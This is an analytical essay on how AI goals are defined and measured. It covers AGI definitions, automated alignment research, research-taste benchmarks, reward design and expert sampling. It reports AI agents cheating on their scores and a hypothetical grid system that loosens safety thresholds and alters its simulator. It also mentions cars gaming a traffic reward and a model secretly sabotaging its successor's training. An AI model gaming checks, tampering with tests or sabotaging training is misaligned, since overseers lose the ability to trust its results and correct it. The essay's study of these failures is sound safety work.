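Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition, and people who need one have chosen one that suits their purpose. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the company's agreement with Microsoft, a major investor, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

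Accountants can check a profit and lawyers can argue about it in court, but it is a very poor measure of intelligence, since a company might earn that much by selling advertisements around a mediocre chatbot. Within the contract, though, the threshold would have redefined AGI, because any system that met it would have been AGI whatever it could or couldn't do. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A panel can consider evidence that a formula leaves out, but its members would still have to decide what counts as AGI.

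*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score covers ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, drawn from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and weighted equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. The ten separate scores are more informative than the total because they show which abilities a system lacks. A system with nine perfect scores that could not remember anything from one day to the next would get 90%, yet it could not hold most jobs.

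Tests designed for people may also measure something different in machines. A person who can recite a great deal of law has usually learned to apply some of it, while a model may be able to recite it without being able to apply it. Wallach and colleagues recommend borrowing social scientists' methods of measurement but warn against simply giving AI systems tests made for humans.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He has suggested first giving a system a large set of tests for which human performance is known. If it passes, people should then spend some time looking for an ordinary cognitive task that it fails. Finding one can overturn a perfect score, so the definition isn't tied to a fixed list of questions, but the result depends on how hard people look.

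| Definition | What people would measure | Whose purpose it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Reported profit threshold | Profits a system can generate | Investors who need to know when their rights change |
| Expert panel | The panel's verdict | Two companies that want a decision neither of them controls |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten scores and their total | Researchers and officials tracking which abilities are missing |
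| Legg's Minimal AGI | Whether anyone can find a typical task the system fails | Forecasters and laboratories that want a single threshold |
| ARC Prize | Efficiency at learning unfamiliar games | Designers who want research to address what models still lack |

One system could be AGI by some of these definitions and not by others. This makes forecasting harder, but it also limits the influence of each definition, much as competition among business school rankings limits the influence of each ranking. A developer whose system passes one test still has to answer people who prefer another. No single measure has come to define general intelligence, though a definition in a contract binds the companies that sign it.

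### Automated research on ten measurable failures

Developers also want AI systems to do safety research, and two studies from August 2026 suggest that the results might be uneven. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These included deception, flattery, invented facts and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

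For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature and then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, use it to train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and receive a score. Agents could build on each other's results, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions. A separate check disqualified any method that made the small model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

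The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. They then took the geometric mean of these results. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. The researchers also hid one more benchmark from the agents.

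The agents reduced all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also improved results on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations, which another AI system conducted and graded, the trained models behaved better in almost every comparison. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Several imperfect measures with different weaknesses thus gave protection, as they did for the thermometer.

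Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for the same benchmarks. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven failures for which people had submitted any. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. It is more telling that agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

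The researchers found agents cheating to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden step. None of the final methods came from these attempts, but the count includes only the cheating that another AI system detected.

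### Judging proposals that have no score

Much safety research has no benchmark to optimise, and someone has to decide which projects are worth starting. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models can make that decision. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers, four of whom scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

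At first the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% among revised judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident. To build the test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the recorded choice 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

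The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, even 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5's agreement rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. The models tended to favour proposals that closely answered the question they had been written for, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

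*TASTE* also uses a proxy. It measures good judgment about research by agreement with ten people, who had about six minutes per proposal for their first scores. A commenter on the forum post about the benchmark objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The filtering also removed the most disputed proposals, which may include the most original ones. A model that correctly rated an idea as valuable when these researchers disliked it would lose points.

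Other tests of research judgment use different proxies. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gathers citations, though it suspects this measure is flawed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals, written from the literature available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. Experts who did not know where the proposals came from gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that the comparison does not simply penalize originality. The models usually found the topics that researchers were working on but missed the specific approaches. Models do poorly on three different proxies, which makes the result more credible than any one proxy would, although all three depend on the opinions of the same research community.

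### Whether effort will follow the measurable failures

Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for their human researchers. A laboratory can now buy steady, visible progress cheaply on problems that have a benchmark, but for other problems it has to pay people who often disagree about which projects are worthwhile. A manager who has to report progress every quarter therefore has a reason to favour problems with benchmarks.

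Public benchmarks cover some risks much better than others. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities that matter to European regulators. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned models' tendency to invent facts and 31.2% their reliability. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without people. Developers and government institutes test for some of these abilities in other ways, but agents like those in Chen's study would have little public material to work on.

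A strong reply to this worry is that the ten failures are real. A model that obeys instructions hidden in an email can leak its user's files, and one that invents facts can mislead a patient. Researchers chose these problems because they mattered and then built the benchmarks, so a benchmark is partly a sign of earlier concern. Fixing such failures cheaply is progress by any reasonable definition of safety, and it could also free human researchers to work on problems that benchmarks don't measure.

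Nobody knows whether laboratories will use the savings that way. Nobody has published figures on how a leading laboratory divides its researchers and computing power between failures that have benchmarks and failures that don't, before and after it began to use such agents. Chen and colleagues warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability, because serious failures may appear only when models work for days at a time, which makes each experiment slow.

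People can work mostly on measurable problems without redefining safety, as long as they remember that other problems exist. Chen and colleagues state that their result does not apply to alignment as a whole. A company would begin to redefine safety if it called a model "aligned" because it had passed tests for the ten failures. A model that passed them all would then count as aligned even if it secretly sabotaged its successor's training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how a laboratory might reach a similar position in good faith. AI agents produce research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor other agents can detect, so the laboratory wrongly concludes that its next model is safe.

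So far this argument is about what could happen, though *TASTE* provides evidence for one part of it. If experienced researchers agree only about half the time on their first reading of a proposal, their approval is a weak check on research that agents produce by the thousand. Chen and colleagues propose that AI systems turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full benchmark so that agents can start working on the failure, but someone would still have to notice it first.

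## Ways to specify AI objectives that keep the measure open to correction

A system may pursue the wrong objective for months before someone notices a failure that no benchmark covers. Researchers have studied how much damage an incomplete objective does if nobody corrects it, and how to write objectives that people can still correct.

### What happens to the values an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI system whose objective includes only some of them. The person wants more of every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The system increases the value of its objective as far as those limits allow.

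Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. Suppose no value can fall below zero and the platform starts with high diversity and well-being.

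| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises at every stage, while total value rises and then falls below its starting level. Law schools made a similar trade when they moved scholarship money from students in need to students with high test scores.

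Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this process converges, the omitted attributes end at their minimum. In the table, that minimum is zero, which limits the damage. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large: moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

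For example, suppose that producing *a* units of revenue lowers well-being by *a*²/10 units, and that well-being can fall without limit. Five units of revenue then produce a net gain of 2.5, ten produce no gain, and a hundred produce a loss of 900. If each unit of revenue always reduced well-being by half a unit, more revenue would always produce a net gain, and leaving well-being out of the objective would do no harm. The theorem therefore applies where each additional gain requires a larger sacrifice than the last, which is common but not universal.

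One remedy is to stop the system from changing anything its objective does not mention. On the platform, this would prevent the harm but also any improvement, because revenue and engagement can grow only by taking attention from diversity and well-being. Attributes that nobody has listed are also hard to protect.

The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At the start, attention spent on revenue adds seven times as much value as attention spent on diversity, so revenue and engagement make a good initial objective. Once all four values reach five, they matter equally, and the designers should stop the system because the total value, 20, is the highest possible. This works only if the system does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere with their changes to the objective. In the model, people can also see the current level of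 every attribute. Real designers would need some evidence about well-being, even though they had left it out of the objective because it was too hard to measure.

### How much a safe objective would have to specify

A designer might hope to avoid all this by writing a good enough objective at the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this would take an impractical amount of information if the system is very capable and its objective judges only outcomes. Under their assumptions, the number of bits the designer must supply is at least

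*D* / *p*.

Here *p* is the chance that a capable system could bring about the single most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The designer has to divide by *p* because a safe outcome is no use if the system cannot reach it. If *p* is one in a million, the objective must in effect contain a contingency plan with about a million safe outcomes.

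Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to forbid in advance.

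The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about how values are related. In the basic theorem, learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other, whereas a person who knows that one blackout is bad can infer a great deal about other blackouts. A second theorem allows for groups of outcomes with equal value. Marklund and colleagues argue that a designer would still have to supply an enormous amount of information, but only by assuming that outcomes within a group are all attainable or unattainable together. Human values probably have much more structure than this. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why fixing one loophole at a time gives no guarantee than for estimating how many bits a real designer needs.

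Marklund and colleagues also prove that pursuing even a poor objective can be better than doing nothing, given the right limit on how strongly the system optimises it. Similarly, moderate training against a reward model improves answers before heavy training makes them worse. Limiting optimisation also limits what the system can achieve, so they suggest updating the objective as people see what the system does. Their theorem assumes an objective fixed in advance and does not show how much updating would help.

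### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers can also build a system to treat its objective as possibly wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only grass, dirt and targets, but after she releases it, the robot encounters lava. The reward includes no penalty for lava because she never thought of it, so a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive straight into it.

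Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method, inverse reward design, treats what Alice wrote as evidence about what she wanted. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. Let *v* be the reward Alice wrote, *w* a reward she might really have wanted, and *M* her test environment. Let *V*(*v*, *w*) be how good the robot's behaviour in *M* would be, judged by *w*, if it followed *v*. Bayes' rule then gives

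*P*(*w* | *v*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(*β* *V*(*v*, *w*)) / *Z*(*w*).

*P*(*w*) is the robot's initial belief about what Alice wants, and *β* is how skilled the robot assumes she is at writing rewards. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the exponential term over every reward she could have written, and dividing by it turns that term into a probability.

Suppose the robot initially gives a 90% chance that lava is harmless to Alice's purposes and a 10% chance that each square of it subtracts ten points. Alice's written reward is strong evidence about grass, but her test map has no lava, so she was equally likely to write that reward in either case. The robot's probabilities for lava therefore stay at 90% and 10%.

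The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose each step loses the robot one point, the direct route takes four steps and crosses two squares of lava, and the detour takes nine steps.

| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if lava is harmless | 4 | 9 |
| Cost if lava is harmful | 24 | 9 |
| Average cost | 6 | 9 |
| Worst cost | 24 | 9 |

A robot that maximised the average of the rewards it considers plausible would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of those rewards, so it takes the detour. In their simulations, such robots entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. The robots that planned for the worst did less well when the written reward depended on a terrain classifier that had categories only for grass, dirt and targets.

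This caution would also make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method works only if the robot's list of possible rewards includes something close to the true one, and it assumes that designers make simple, random mistakes rather than systematic ones.

Inverse reward design helps in situations the designer did not consider, but it relies on the designer's judgment in familiar ones. The makers of the hospital algorithm had data on the same kinds of patients it would later score. A system using inverse reward design would therefore have treated their choice of cost as evidence that ranking those patients by cost was close to what they wanted. To correct that mistake, people had to compare the scores with patients' actual illnesses.

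### Improving a reward after its designer has written it

Later work has made reward design more interactive. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each test environment and combines these as independent evidence about the true reward. The designer doesn't have to find a single reward that works in every environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also drops the requirement that the true reward be a weighted sum, as long as Bayesian inference over the possible rewards is feasible.

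*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a system that helps designers find situations they overlooked. After the designer writes a reward, the system searches a large collection of simulated environments for the one that would be most informative about the true reward, and the designer revises the reward to work there too. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments faster than other ways of choosing tests. The method can only find problems the simulator can produce, so if designers left lava out of the simulator, the tests would not show how the robot behaves around it.

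*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a reward that already fails badly. In one example, a fleet of self-driving cars is rewarded for the average speed of traffic. The cars learn to block a motorway slip road, because traffic flows faster when nobody can join it. To repair the reward, a person compares pairs of simulations, one from the system trained on the flawed reward and one from some other driver, and says which is better. The method uses these judgements to learn a correction to the original reward, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high, and then repeats the process.

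By the end of the tests, this method matched or beat every alternative in all four environments, including simulations of insulin treatment and pandemic restrictions. However, the researchers generated the "human" answers from the true reward, which a real designer does not have. The experiments show that good comparisons can repair a bad reward quickly, but not whether real people would notice the blocked slip road, particularly if they had come to think of good traffic as fast traffic.

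### Objectives written in words

Developers of language models can describe what they want in ordinary prose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026 version) describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its models to have. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI revised the Spec on 18 August 2026 to add a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and to clarify how a model should handle false premises.

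Designers who write objectives in prose can include goals that have no measure, such as honesty or concern for a user's long-term interests. But prose cannot train a model by itself. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. To rank responses, a grader has to decide which ones fit the text better, so what the model learns about "honest" depends on how the grader applied the word.

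Suppose a developer's document forbids flattery, and a model gives 100 flattering answers in a test. Sixty contain open praise, and the other forty endorse a bad plan without it. A grader that recognises only open praise penalises the sixty. After training, the open praise disappears, so the grader reports no flattery, although the model may still endorse as many bad plans as before. The document is unchanged, but in training "flattery" has come to mean open praise. Lavender's operators reportedly changed the meaning of "Hamas operative" similarly, through training data and settings, while the military's written rule stayed the same.

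The written text still lets anyone argue that the grader was wrong, for example by comparing the sentence about flattery with an answer that endorses a ruinous business plan. A reward model trained only on people's choices has no such sentence to cite. OpenAI's guidelines against flattery made it easier to call its 2025 update a mistake. A revision like the one in August 2026 is also dated and written down, so outsiders can see what the company changed, but they cannot see a change in the grader unless the developer discloses it.

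How much freedom a grader has depends on how the developer writes the document. Azar describes the new constitution as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. A principle can cover unforeseen cases that a strict rule might fit badly, but it is harder to check and leaves more to the grader's judgment. To find out whether a grader has drifted, a developer could have people mark the same answers blind and publish how often they and the grader disagree.

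### From stated objectives to measurable outcomes

Most designers of smaller systems still need a numerical reward. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) sets out a procedure that people without expertise in reinforcement learning could follow.

The designer first lists everything the system should do, then asks why each item matters until reaching what Shi and Knox call fundamental objectives. For a car, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks both serve the objective of saving time. The designer then finds measurable outcomes for each objective.

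| Initial objectives | Fundamental objective | Measurable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic and roadworks | Minimise time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls and save fuel | Minimise cost | Trip cost |
| Drive safely | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk |
| Drive smoothly | Minimise passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction |

Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, seems a risky proxy for collisions because a car that brakes hard to avoid hitting a cyclist scores badly. The "why" questions help here because the table still contains the word "collisions", so a reader can see the mismatch between jerk and what it is meant to measure.

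The next step removes redundant measures. The designer draws a diagram of which outcomes cause which others, and an algorithm finds the cheapest set of measures that covers every outcome that matters. An outcome counts as covered if the designer measures it directly or has covered all of its causes. If only hard braking and sharp turns caused discomfort, measuring both would make a passenger survey unnecessary. Under this rule, the makers of the hospital algorithm could not have used cost in place of illness, because cost is an effect of illness and not a cause. But the rule works only if the diagram is complete. If bumpy roads also cause discomfort and the designer forgot them, the objective will not penalize the system for driving on them.

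Finally, the designer sets the weights by answering questions about hypothetical trips. If she prefers a trip that is ten minutes faster but costs $4 more, she values a minute at 40 cents or more. If she refuses the same saving at $6, she values a minute at no more than 60 cents. The method chooses each question to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. It assumes that her answers are consistent and that the value of a trip is a weighted sum of its outcomes. Shi and Knox support the procedure with proofs and examples, but they report no experiments on whether it produces better rewards than designers' usual trial and error.

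The procedure assumes that every fundamental objective has a set of measurable outcomes that captures it. Where an objective has none, the paper says that "one may consider redefining the fundamental objectives", and it recommends breaking the objective into more concrete parts that have measurable proxies.

Sometimes this is good advice. "Maximise happiness" is too vague to guide a car, and a designer who replaces it with short waits and a quiet cabin has probably clarified what she wanted. CarCorp's staff also had to work out what they meant by a good lead. The designer makes the change openly, before the system runs, and can explain it to others.

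A designer may change a goal only because she cannot measure it. Suppose she wants a car to be considerate to other road users but has no sensor for consideration, so she redefines the objective as keeping two metres away from them. A car that keeps its distance while blocking a wheelchair user's only route across the road still meets the new objective. Each part of a new definition may be reasonable, yet together they may omit what made the original goal important. This can do harm because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved, a system that optimises hard may sacrifice what its objective omits.

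The designer could reduce this risk by keeping "considerate" on the list of objectives, marking it as unmeasured, and having people review some of the car's trips to see whether it drove considerately. The car would still train on distance, but a considerate driver would remain the standard for judging it.

### Several proxies, expert samples and decisions left to people

When a system can game its proxies, Shi and Knox propose using a more diverse set, so that the system can satisfy all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wanted. If three checks each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, only one bad answer in a thousand passes all three. As many as one in ten may pass if the checks share a flaw.

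Even independent checks protect less well against a system that searches for answers that pass them. Among 10,000 bad answers, about ten will pass all three checks by chance, and training may find and reinforce them.

Expert judgment is usually too expensive to use on every case, but using it on a random sample can be enough to estimate how often a proxy is wrong. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year, and experts spend half an hour on each of 1,000 chosen at random, or 500 hours in all. If they find 80 mistakes, the error rate is probably between 6% and 10%. The sample has to include people the system rejected as well as those it selected, or it will miss errors like the ten undetected fighters in the imaginary town. The experts should also judge each case before they see the system's answer.

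Disagreement among the specialists limits what the sample can show. The safety researchers who first scored proposals for *TASTE* agreed little more often than chance, so a model's disagreement with any one of them would have meant very little. Having two specialists judge each case separately shows how much of the apparent error comes from the specialists. The sample will also usually miss rare disasters. If one decision in 100,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including one.

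A developer who finds the sample useful will be tempted to train on it. The system may then learn what those specialists tend to approve, which would make their judgments another proxy. The sample would remain a check if the developer kept every sample out of training and drew a new one, with some new judges, each time.

An institution can also bar software from making certain decisions. An army might forbid it to propose individuals as targets, or a hospital might require a doctor's agreement before anyone loses a place in a care programme. Such a rule works best when it is easy to tell which decisions it covers. A ban on automatic decisions to kill a person is fairly clear, but a ban on automatic decisions "in serious cases" requires a measure of seriousness, which can drift like any other. The person who decides also needs enough time and information to disagree with the software. Officers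 formally made the decisions about Lavender's suspects, but some said they spent 20 seconds on each one.

| Safeguard | Can reveal or prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several proxies | A flaw in one measure | Misses flaws that the measures share |
| Expert judgment on a random sample | Common errors, including a shared flaw | Misses rare errors and those experts also make |
| Decisions reserved for people | Automatic use of a bad category where mistakes are irreversible | People may approve the software's answers, or drift themselves |

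Reserving decisions for people can also reduce accuracy, because statistical rules often predict recorded outcomes better than experts do. It is most justified where a mistake cannot be undone and the person it harms cannot contest it. Elsewhere, a rule with regular expert checks may be safer than either a rule or an expert alone, because the checks can expose a bad category and the rule treats similar cases the same way.

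### Whether misalignment with a complex goal can be measured

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that it is "impossible in principle" to measure how far a proxy is from a sufficiently complex goal. LaCroix reasons that one would first have to state the goal formally, but every formal statement of a complex goal is itself a proxy. If people had a reliable measure of the gap, they could use it to build a better proxy, and since they cannot do that, the attempt to measure is circular. Decisions about using a system must then rest on weighing possible harms and benefits under uncertainty.

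The argument is strong against benchmarks that people treat as the definitive test of alignment. A fairness benchmark contains someone's definition of fairness, and a high score cannot show that the definition is right. For the same reason, a company cannot prove its model is aligned by adding more tests of its own.

Measuring the gap between a proxy and a goal does not require a formula for the goal. A doctor can recognise that a patient needs care without a complete definition of need. If the doctor judges 1,000 randomly chosen patients, comparing those judgments with the proxy gives an estimate of how often the two disagree. The judgments are slow and expensive to collect, which makes it hard to turn them into a better proxy for training but does not prevent the estimate. The hospital study measured part of such a gap, between predicted cost and illness.

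The same reply applies to LaCroix's main example. Police forces use arrest records to predict crime, though the records partly reflect where officers patrolled. A survey asking randomly chosen residents whether they have been victims of crime would provide evidence that does not depend on patrols. Such surveys do not give the true crime rate either, because they miss some crimes and people misremember others, but they can still show that a prediction system is sending officers to the wrong places.

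A defender of the claim could answer that the doctor and the survey are proxies too, so checking a measure against them is still circular. This is correct, but the circularity need not prevent improvement, since physicists improved the concept of temperature with imperfect thermometers. Expert judgment can play a similar role only if other evidence, such as patients' later outcomes, can correct the experts. For goals such as a just society, there may be little such evidence, so LaCroix's pessimism is more convincing there.

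Experts also cannot settle whose goals count. LaCroix writes that a system can be well aligned with its developers' aims but badly aligned with the interests of the people it affects. For example, car dealers might judge a credit model wrong in 5% of sampled cases, while borrowers might judge it wrong in 20%. A regulator deciding whether to allow the model could use both figures, but neither is the model's true misalignment, and averaging them would hide the conflict. LaCroix recommends audits, independent evaluation and incident reports, which could hardly work without such estimates.

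No single number can capture how well a system serves a complex goal, but people can still detect and roughly measure particular ways in which it fails. Experts can do this by reviewing a random sample of the system's work, as long as they can tell good work from bad. If an AI system writes safety arguments with errors too subtle for any reviewer to find, reviewing a sample of them will measure only how persuasive they are.
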